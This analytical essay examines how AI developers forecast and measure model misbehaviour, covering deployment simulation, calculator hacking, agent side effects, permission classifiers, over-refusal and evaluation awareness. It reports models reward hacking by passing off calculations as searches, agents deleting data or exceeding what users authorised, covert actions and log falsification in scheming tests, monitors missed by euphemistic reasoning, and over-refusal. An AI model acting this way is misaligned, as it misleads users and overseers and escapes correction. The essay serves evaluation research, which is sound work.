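Williams and colleagues point out that simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and argue that such changes matter most. They are right, but selecting those categories disadvantages the baseline, which forecasts no change and so by definition has an error of at least 1.5 in each. In the nine categories that changed less, where the baseline's error must be below 1.5, simulation had the smaller error in only three.

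Before launch, a team has forecasts but no outcomes, so it would need to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In five of these, the rate moved in the forecast direction: lying about tools rose, while violent wrongdoing, needless requests for confirmation, claims of real-world experience and spoken evaluation awareness fell. The other three forecasts were for falls in harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but all three rose, so a team that trusted those forecasts would have been wrongly reassured.

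### Forecasts revised after release

The forecasts went through three versions. Williams and colleagues registered the first on 6 March 2026 and describe it as made before GPT-5.4's release. However, the system card is dated 5 March, and Vice's *Everything We Know About OpenAI's New GPT-5.4 Thinking Model* (2026) gives that day as the release date. The researchers' schedule also implies a 5 March release, since their measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after deployment. The discrepancy hardly affects the test, because measurements had not begun when the first version was registered, and OpenAI had already published its forecasts for disallowed content in the system card.

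The changes made after the release matter more. The researchers made their replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the launch.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. One was in the code that converted Challenging Prompts scores into rates, and fixing it strengthened that baseline. The other was a copying error, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was, and correcting it was enough to shift the average difference from favouring simulation to favouring that assumption.

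| Version | Better than no change (20 categories) | p | Better than Challenging Prompts (9 categories) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 | 0.64 | 7 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before outcomes seen | 12 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after outcomes seen | 11 | 0.66 | 6 | 0.047 |

The last p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory, because they changed an input after seeing the results. With nine categories there are only 512 ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them give a result at least as favourable to simulation as the real one. Two more would have raised p above 0.05. The researchers reported both corrections, though each weakened their case. The public registration lets outsiders check what they forecast and when, but outsiders still have to trust OpenAI for the outcomes.

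A launch team could have used only the first version, and it did not significantly beat either baseline. In the card, OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behaviour. The study found that lying about tools and calculator hacking then each became about three times as common, and extremism about five times, although even lying about tools affected only 0.2% of responses. OpenAI had also expected real violation rates to be lower than the card's estimates, because other safeguards operate alongside the model, but the study observed higher rates in ten of the 11 disallowed-content categories. The card and the study give different rates for GPT-5.2 in some categories (60 and 89 per 100,000 for sexual content), so they may not be fully comparable, but the comparison gives no sign that the published estimates were cautious.

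### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is both the study's best example of discovering a new failure and the subject of its worst forecast. In this behaviour, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had performed a search. If a user asks for the total cost of the mortgage, the model might enter 1,450 × 300 into the tool and present the result as something it had looked up. The total may be right, but the user would be misled about where it came from.

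OpenAI classifies this behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training in ways the designers did not intend. Sheahan and Carroll write that GPT-5.1 learned to invoke search superficially. The GPT-5.4 card calls the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model benefited from not having to cite a source, since a calculation doesn't need one.

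The use of a browser as a calculator first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that launch and concluded that the audit would have revealed the problem before release. The old conversations did not need to contain examples of the behaviour, because GPT-5.1 produced it when answering ordinary requests. Someone writing synthetic tests would have had to think of the behaviour beforehand.

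The audit found the failure in its only attempt, which is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a detection rate as low as 5%. The failure was also fairly common, and the researchers already knew it existed. They call the result limited positive evidence that the audit finds new failures. As they had predicted, their audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new kind of misalignment, but the formal version of that claim assumes that the audit never misses a failure with ten or more cases in the sample.

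For GPT-5.4, the method forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The observed rate was 35.2. Chance can't explain the difference, since a rate of 35.2 would produce about 70 cases in 200,000 replayed answers and a rate of 1.7 only three or four. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

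### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because users send the new model different conversations. Once GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own, the researchers could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the full forecast error, expressed as a ratio that can be above or below 1. The first factor on the right compares two replays of the same model, from old and new prefixes, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The last factor compares replayed and real answers from the same model on the same kind of traffic, so any gap must come from the replay environment. If the replay halves a failure rate and the old prefixes double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right.

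The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment therefore accounted for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their sampling pipeline differed from the one that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking depends on how a model uses its browser, so an inaccurate copy of the tools could suppress it. OpenAI has also built a tool simulator for coding agents, whose work depends even more on their environment.

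The 2.5 figure may be too optimistic. The researchers measured the effect of old prefixes in the faulty environment, and an environment that suppresses a behaviour could also hide the difference between old and new conversations. The four models also followed one another closely and worked in similar ways. A launch that gave users a new kind of tool could change their requests much more, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their result as evidence about such a launch.

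The decomposition helps explain why simulation predicted the direction of change better than the rate. The forecast direction comes from comparing the old and new models' simulated rates, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out. For harassment, GPT-5.2's rate was 56.0 per 100,000 in production but 37.6 in replay. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was therefore far below the old production rate, even though the two replayed rates were nearly the same. An evaluator could correct for this by multiplying the old production rate by the ratio of the new replayed rate to the old one. This changes the harassment forecast to 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54.4, and reduces the error from 1.7 to 1.2. But the same correction would raise the error for non-violent wrongdoing from about 1.1 to 1.4, so the bias is evidently not the same for every model.

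OpenAI used the method again for its next model, GPT-5.5, while these problems remained. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the pipeline as "still experimental" and reports "sometimes significant biases" that appeared when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The replay suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that the software that removes personal details from conversations was causing false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models, in which case the bias would not cancel out when they were compared.

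OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison between two models is easier to get right than a forecast of how often either will fail. The card also still reports Challenging Prompts.

### One model, different weeks

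A model's failure rate changes while it is in use, so even a perfect replay can't produce a single correct rate. Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates within each model's deployment and between adjacent deployments. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between one model and the next. Variation between models was larger only above the 75th percentile.

Some of this variation comes not from users but from changes OpenAI makes after release, such as edits to the system prompt, and some comes from chance. If the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were spread evenly over the roughly seven weeks of sampling, a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear once or twice a week, so one extra case could double the weekly rate. This analysis excludes GPT-5.4 because its data cover only two weeks.

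The variation affects which old conversations an evaluator should replay. For the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the prefixes came from 11 December to 31 January, a period that includes the Christmas holidays, and the outcomes came from 12 to 26 March. The researchers chose a long window to broaden coverage and guard against seasonal effects. They now think the most recent traffic would probably have worked better, but they haven't yet shown this with new forecasts.

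An evaluator could also publish a range based on how much the old model's rate varied from week to week. If the rate of hate normally varied twofold, a forecast of 25 per 100,000 would become a range of about 18 to 35, and the observed 39 would fall just outside it.

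## Side effects of actions and of safeguards

A grader can recognise a hateful answer by reading it, but may miss a side effect, because side effects happen in files, databases and other people's work, which a conversation describes only in part. The damage may also go unnoticed until someone looks for what is missing.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user said "cancel my job", and a coding agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The harm depends on who owned that job, which can't be determined from the request alone. Similarly, uploading code to a private repository is routine, but a command that looks the same may leak the code if the repository is public.

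### The message that reveals the damage

In Sheahan's spreadsheet case, the model wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, although the user may have meant only certain cells. Sheahan classes this as a minor violation of the Model Spec, under which models should state their assumptions and ask when appropriate. If an evaluator cuts the trace immediately after the macro, the grader can still see an ambiguous request, a destructive command and no backup, which is enough to fault the model for not asking. But the grader can no longer see that the model guessed wrong, that the user ran the macro, or that all the data disappeared.

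The cut also makes it impossible to count how often this happens. Suppose 100 users send the same ambiguous request, 30 of them mean cells, and the model always deletes rows. All 100 traces look alike up to the cut, so a consistent grader flags either all of them or none. All 100 answers are careless, but at most 30 users lose data. To find the actual number, the evaluator needs the spreadsheets. The later messages alone would give only a minimum.

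Deployment simulation always discards the messages that came after the point where the candidate model takes over, but an evaluator could still show them to the grader and not to the candidate. If the user later wrote "I only meant the cells", that shows what the user wanted, whichever model is answering. The grader would then need to judge separately whether the candidate acted reasonably on what it knew and whether its code would have destroyed data. Otherwise the grader might blame the candidate for not guessing what only the later message made clear.

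Anthropic similarly separates the harm an action causes from whether the user asked for it when grading real coding sessions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model rated harm from 0, for a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that a deletion the user ordered would not count as the agent's overreach.

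Anthropic's safety systems had flagged all of the sessions, which came from users who had opted in to data use. Some users approved each action themselves, while others used auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions for them. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages do not establish that auto mode caused less harm, because they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, 24 seriously harmful sessions in each mode would produce the same percentages if the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Anthropic does not report the flag rates, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode.

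### Replaying an agent's surroundings

An evaluator can replay a question about mortgages with little more than the text, but replaying a deletion also requires the disk, databases and network services as they were at that moment. Williams and colleagues note that a coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change this state, and that rebuilding it exactly may be infeasible. The live systems are not a safe substitute, because an unreleased model could damage them.

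In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), a language model simulates tools in a fictional setting, so its responses only have to fit the scenario. OpenAI's simulator builds on this idea but has to continue a real session, in which each command would have had a definite result. Williams and colleagues therefore gave the simulator four aids.

| Aid | What the simulator can do with it | Where it helps less |
|---|---|---|
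| The original trajectory | Repeat a recorded result, adapt it to a similar call, or reproduce a temporary outage | The candidate takes a different path from the old model |
| The codebase from the time of the session, in a container | Run a command on the files and return the real result | The command depends on a network or another system |
| A database of past tool calls and responses | Imitate the usual form of a tool's response | The facts in those responses belong to other sessions |
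| Read-only access to network services | Look up what a request would probably have returned | The action would change the service, or the service has changed since |

According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulator that doesn't reproduce outages could make a candidate model look safer than it is.

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI employees, sampled at random from those for which the company had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid the final turn with simulated tools. A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 then read the shared beginning and both endings, in random order, and had to pick the real ending. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid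 helped on its own, and the gains appeared to be additive.

### Realistic responses and correct ones

A simulated response can look real and still be wrong. Suppose the candidate deletes old entries from a remote database, and the simulator reports in the right format that 212 rows are gone. On the real system, the same command might have removed two million rows, or failed because the candidate lacked permission. The discriminator has no access to the database, so it can't detect the error. The error also affects what the candidate does next, since it might have stopped and warned the user if the response had reported two million deletions.

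With read-only access, the simulator has to record the changes it pretends to make. If the candidate deletes a remote branch and then lists the branches to check, the real service will still list it, because the deletion was only simulated. The simulator has to leave that branch out of the results. Otherwise, the deletion will seem to have failed, and the candidate may try a more forceful command.

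The original trajectory probably helps the simulator most when the candidate repeats what the old model did. When the candidate does something else, new side effects are more likely and the simulator has to invent more. Its average accuracy over all sessions could therefore look good even if it gets the most important responses wrong. An evaluator could check for this by running a sample of commands on a disposable system with known contents and comparing the results with the simulator's responses. The comparison should cover which objects changed, whether the system refused permission, and whether anyone could undo the change.

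The 49.5% is also weaker evidence of realism than it seems. OpenAI used agents to revise the prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the discriminator harder to fool. Improving both is better than holding one fixed, but the result still covers only one simulator and one discriminator. Since both run on GPT-5.4, they may miss the same flaws, such as a build that finishes implausibly fast. The two endings also came from different models, so a good enough discriminator might have told them apart by style even if the simulated tools had been perfect. The discriminator did no better than chance, which suggests that it missed some real differences.

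An average near 50% can also result from errors in opposite directions. If simulated endings passed as real in 20% of short sessions and 79% of long ones, and the two were equally common, the average would be 49.5%, even though the discriminator's choices were far from random in both groups. A stronger test would use trajectories not used for tuning and a new discriminator built on another company's model.

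Anthropic arranged a held-out test of this kind for auto mode. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

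Williams and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, its failure rates were similar to those in OpenAI's real internal traffic. This comparison is more relevant to forecasting than whether the endings look real, but it would miss damage that neither set of traces records. OpenAI's data are private, and its employees may use the agent differently from its customers.

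### Blocking harmful actions and harmless ones

A developer can reduce side effects by blocking risky actions, but this will also block some harmless ones. Anthropic measured how often an early version of auto mode allowed risky actions and how often it blocked harmless ones. In auto mode, a fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags.

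| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The classifier missed 17% of the real cases, three times the share it missed of the synthetic ones, but the two sets contain different behaviour. In the real cases, an agent trying to help did more than its user had authorised, while the synthetic cases were attempts to send private data elsewhere. The 17% is also uncertain because there were only 52 real cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

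In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This helps explain why the real cases are hard. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code. Someone writing a test about leaking data, by contrast, can leave out the question of consent.

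A recorded approval doesn't prove that the user gave informed consent. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment made for the study and risked nothing of their own, so people may be more careful with their own files. Still, a grader who treats every approval as informed consent will probably overlook many side effects that users did not want.

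The rate of false blocks, in which the classifier stops a harmless action, is higher per session than per action. If the classifier checks 100 harmless actions in a session and has a 0.4% chance of blocking each one, about a third of such sessions will have at least one false block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a 0.4% error rate, false blocks alone could account for that 10% if the classifier checked 26 harmless actions per session, so the figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct. A false block usually does little harm, since the agent gets a message and can try another way.

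Restrictions on an agent's environment can have larger side effects. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 benchmark tasks, with and without security rules like those of a large organisation. The strictest rules limited network access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under these rules, the success rates of all 12 agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their running costs rose by 16% to 167%. The agents rarely gave up early, and most of the extra failures were runs that reached the time limit or ended with a wrong solution, so a search for refusals would miss these effects.

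Scoring can exaggerate how much restrictions reduce agents' success. Seven of the tasks had no solution that obeyed the rules. On another task, agents succeeded in 97.2% of runs without restrictions and apparently in none with them. Davidovich and colleagues found that the scoring script was rejecting valid solutions because it checked for details the task had not required. After they fixed the script, the success rate with restrictions was 80.6%.

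### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can also refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *ORFuzz* (2025) counts a refusal as an over-refusal only if the request is harmless and the model refuses for safety reasons, so declining to open a file because it is missing does not count.

Synthetic tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026), for example, instructs a model to write natural, harmless questions with sensitive terms that might trigger a refusal. A question about how a poison affects the liver might qualify. Refusal rates on such tests should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the tests leave out nearly all ordinary requests, such as those for cake recipes.

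*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on one such set, OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the blocked or refused prompts. Retraining the model to be more willing to help would not reduce the number the classifier blocks.

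Detecting refusals by their opening words can distort comparisons between models. Across all the study's prompts, some of which were harmful, this method gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5. Language-model judges that read the answers put the rates at 20.9% and 11.5%, which reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to less than twofold. GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal and then answered, while Opus 5 refused in conversational language that the method missed.

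Refusal rates on real traffic are far lower. In 2025, Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that screens conversations for dangerous content, on a random sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for a later version. A sample of 5,000 would contain only two or three refusals at that rate, so measuring the rate reliably takes a much larger sample.

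| Material | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts from OR-Bench-Hard | Prompts to Opus 5 that the classifier blocked or the model refused | 23.6% |
| 5,000 real Claude conversations | Extra refusals with the first Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38 points |
| Real Claude traffic | Refusals with the later version | 0.05% |

These figures concern different safeguards and different requests, so they don't show that the synthetic test was wrong. The production rates also include correct refusals. None of the studies discussed here reports the same safeguard's refusal rates on both synthetic boundary questions and a random sample of harmless real requests, which would show how well the first rate predicts the second.

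Both kinds of result could be accurate for a single safeguard. If 0.2% of harmless traffic resembled OR-Bench-Hard, and the safeguard refused 23.6% of those requests and nothing else, it would refuse 0.047% of harmless traffic. But it would refuse about 6% of requests from a biologist who asked such questions a quarter of the time. To find out whether a safeguard is tolerable for biologists, an evaluator has to sample biologists' traffic, because the average over all users can hide a serious problem for a few.

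Anthropic's later announcements show why a reduction in refusals also needs a denominator. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology questions caused about 85% fewer switches from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. That could be a drop from 1% of biology questions to 0.15%, or from 40% to 6%. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but part of that reduction comes from the company now permitting the model to search for software vulnerabilities, rather than from a more accurate classifier.

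### Side effects without a refusal

A safeguard can make an answer worse without blocking the request. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 restricted users' requests about developing frontier language models without notifying them. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it apologised and made them visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company explains that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives, because visible ones can be probed and so have to be more robust.

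While the restriction was hidden, a search for refusals would have missed this safeguard, and a user could easily have blamed the model for a poor answer. To detect the safeguard's effect, an evaluator would have had to compare answers to the same requests with and without it, which only Anthropic could do.

Switching to a weaker model is easier to detect but still complicates a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards sent to Claude Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. Switching did not necessarily cause the 5-point gap, because the diverted tasks may have been harder. The overall rate describes the product that customers can use. Neither it nor the 22.8%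 measures how Fable 5 would score on the whole test without safeguards, because the first includes tasks sent to Opus 4.8 and the second leaves those tasks out.

### What a refusal does to a conversation

Counting refusals doesn't measure their effects on users. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of real conversations to estimate one of these effects, on whether the user sends another message after the model's first response. Comparing all refused requests with all answered ones would be misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does.

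Kireyev instead relied on the randomness in models' responses. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so comparing such pairs holds the request almost constant. Let T be 1 if the model refused. Let Y(1) be 1 if the user would continue after a refusal, and Y(0) be 1 if the user would continue after an answer. The quantity of interest is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

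the average change in the chance of continuing among the conversations that the model refused. Only one of the two outcomes happens in any conversation, so Kireyev estimated the other from similar requests, using their wording and a score for how risky they were. The estimate is wrong if something else affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue, such as a feature of the request that these measures miss.

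The study produced 13 sufficiently precise estimates, each for one model on one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For Koala-13b, the simple comparison gave a 21-point drop, but the adjusted comparison gave a 3-point drop, which was compatible with no effect.

The same version of GPT-4o had an estimated drop of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests. An evaluator who used only the risky sample would have underestimated the effect of refusals in general traffic. Both estimates cover only requests with at least a slight risk score, but users in the two samples evidently reacted differently.

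Users may continue a conversation because they haven't gotten what they asked for, so continuation is not always a good sign. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Of the non-empty messages after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the request. The study doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so it counts users who leave after a justified refusal the same as those who leave after an unjustified one. To measure the harm from over-refusal, an evaluator would need to label the requests and estimate the effect for the harmless ones alone.

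A safeguard can look better over time if its refusals also drive some people away from the product, an effect Kireyev did not measure. Suppose biologists send 1,000 of every 100,000 requests, and the safeguard refuses 200 of them and no others. The refusal rate is 0.2%. If half the biologists leave, the rate falls to about 0.1% even though the safeguard has not changed. An evaluator can check for this by running each new version of the safeguard on requests saved from before the biologists left.

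## Whether models recognise tests and behave differently

Saved requests and replayed conversations predict a model's behaviour only if the model responds to them as it would to a customer. A model that recognises a test might respond differently, and developers have usually expected such a model to behave better than it would in use. For example, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a training method reduced the o3 model's covert actions, which withhold or distort information that matters to the task, from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. OpenAI cautions that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have skewed the results.

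At OpenAI in November, Hsu and Arnesen (2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*) found instead that all six models they studied did worse in a safety test than in comparable real work.

### Four things called evaluation awareness

Suppose a coding agent is clearing old log files and finds a note in the folder: "Audit hold, do not delete before June." The folder is part of a test. "Evaluation awareness" can refer to any of four facts about this agent:

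1. It can tell the test folder from a real developer's folder if someone asks.
2. It writes in its reasoning that this looks like a test.
3. It guesses what the test measures.
4. It treats the note differently from how it would treat the same note in a customer's folder.

To measure how well a model can tell tests from real use, researchers show it complete traces of both kinds and ask which is which. A high score proves that the traces contain cues the model can use, but not that the agent used them while it was working and had not been asked to tell the two apart.

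A monitor measures spoken awareness by reading the agent's written reasoning and marking any mention of a test. This rate is probably too low, because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it and a monitor can miss unusual wording. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was grading it. They needed extensive manual review to notice this.

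A monitor can also record what the agent thinks the test is for. An agent may recognise a test and still misjudge its purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that should refuse dangerous instructions in a test but concludes that the test rewards following every instruction.

To show that recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour, an experiment must alter only the agent's belief about whether it is being tested. Comparing runs in which the agent mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't isn't enough. For example, an oddly worded audit note might make the agent suspicious and also be harder to interpret, so the agent would fail more often in the suspicious runs even if the suspicion had no effect.

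Researchers at OpenAI also measure a broader category, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. It covers any reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. An agent that keeps the files because a monitor might catch the deletion is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

Metagaming and bad behaviour do not consistently rise and fall together. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late stage of o3's capability training with the released model. In a test that gives the model a reason to answer questions badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model in the second test stopped reasoning about oversight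 or only stopped writing it down. During capability training, metagaming increased in another test, while the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

### GPT-5.2 in tests, replays and real use

In June 2026, as part of their work on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's production traffic, its answers when conversations from that traffic were replayed, and a set of traditional evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete trace and classified it as production traffic or an evaluation. Monitors checked the reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for metagaming.

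| Percentage of GPT-5.2 traces | Detector says "evaluation" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Scheming tests | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51 | 0 | 16.91 |
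| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89 | 0 | 0.84 |

The detector labelled nearly every traditional evaluation correctly, but its reasoning suggests that it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called `solution.py`. Its mistakes on production traffic fit this explanation, since many involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments, which look like benchmark items.

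The near-perfect score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would recognise a test disguised as ordinary work. A harder trial would pair AIME problems with competition problems that real users had pasted into ChatGPT. If the detector labelled both kinds as evaluations equally often, it would be recognising exam-style mathematics rather than tests of the model.

A model's ability to recognise tests can also differ greatly from how often it mentions them. The scheming tests, which look for hidden misbehaviour, consist of 15 datasets. In eight of them, the monitor never found GPT-5.2 mentioning an alignment test, although the detector identified at least 99.66% of the traces in each. The model may have recognised those tests without saying so, or it may not have considered whether they were tests until asked.

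The 26.80% for scheming tests needs similar care, because about 97% of the positive cases come from a single dataset. That dataset supplied some 6,000 of the 10,000 traces, and its name, "Sabotage safety eval", suggests that the task involves a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 43.68% of that dataset's traces, but in only about 1.8% of those from the other 14 datasets combined. Metagaming falls too, from 61.87% to about 11%. Both rates are still far above those in production, but they depend heavily on which tests a developer includes and how often it runs each.

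These rates also depend on the monitor. In their forecasting study, Williams and colleagues report 10.3 mentions of an evaluation per 100,000 production responses for GPT-5.2. The 0.018% here, for the same model, is 18 per 100,000. Both figures are tiny, but a developer comparing two models could mistake a difference of this size for a real change if the monitors or samples differed.

The results for replayed conversations are encouraging. All three rates are within a factor of 2.6 of those in production, and where they differ, the replay shows less awareness. The largest relative difference is in spoken awareness, which appeared in roughly 54 production traces and 21 replayed ones. Replaying ordinary chats evidently adds few cues that GPT-5.2 can detect. A stronger model might detect others, and the result covers only chats in which most of the text is real. Agent sessions with simulated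 tools create more chances for mistakes. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison, because the production conversations and several of the tests are private.

Williams and colleagues also had monitors rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming affected the model's decisions. The average was 0.08 in production, 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests. Most of that difference comes from how often metagaming occurred. If traces without metagaming scored zero, traces with it averaged about 67 in production, 82 in the scheming tests and 96 in the reward-hacking tests. These scores are monitors' judgments based on the model's reasoning and actions, and they don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't reasoned about oversight.

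### Six models that ignored more warnings in the test

Hsu and Arnesen compared behaviour directly, using long agent tasks in which the agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. They define the gap between evaluation and production as the difference between a model's performance in the test and its performance on production decisions that "test a comparable distinction". A test item and a production case must therefore present a similar choice, such as whether to go on deleting after finding the audit note, but their code and requests can differ.

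The news site Infobae reports figures for a test called "Respect warnings" and for production cases from anonymised logs of OpenAI's Codex. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases.

If the models had been behaving well for the evaluator's benefit, they should have scored higher in the test than in production. But a gap can also arise without any change in behaviour, because the test cases only approximately match those in production. Suppose a model respects 90% of plain warnings and 50% of ambiguous ones in both settings. If every warning in the test is ambiguous and half of those in production are plain, the model will score 50% in the test and 70% in production, a 20-point gap caused entirely by the difference in warnings. This is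 a real risk because OpenAI designs such evaluations to elicit known misbehaviour, which gives the people writing the warnings a reason to make them easy to ignore.

Even in the production cases, the rate of spoken awareness is high enough to suggest that these are unusual moments. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had earlier found metagaming, confirmed by manual review, in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations. The lowest rate of spoken awareness in Hsu and Arnesen's production cases is 460 times as high. The models, monitors and traffic differ, but the choice of cases probably also matters, since a warning in the middle of a real task may look like something an evaluator would plant.

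### The effect of a wrong guess

Hsu and Arnesen propose that the models' guesses about the purpose of the test help explain the gap. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 46.1% of all attempts, but in 61.3% of those in which they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings and only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads, which the agent should ignore.

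This helps explain the failures, since an agent that mistakes the audit note for an injection will ignore it and keep deleting. Ignoring the note would pass a prompt injection test, but it is a failure here. Hsu and Arnesen also found the largest gaps in the models that most often wrote down a wrong objective.

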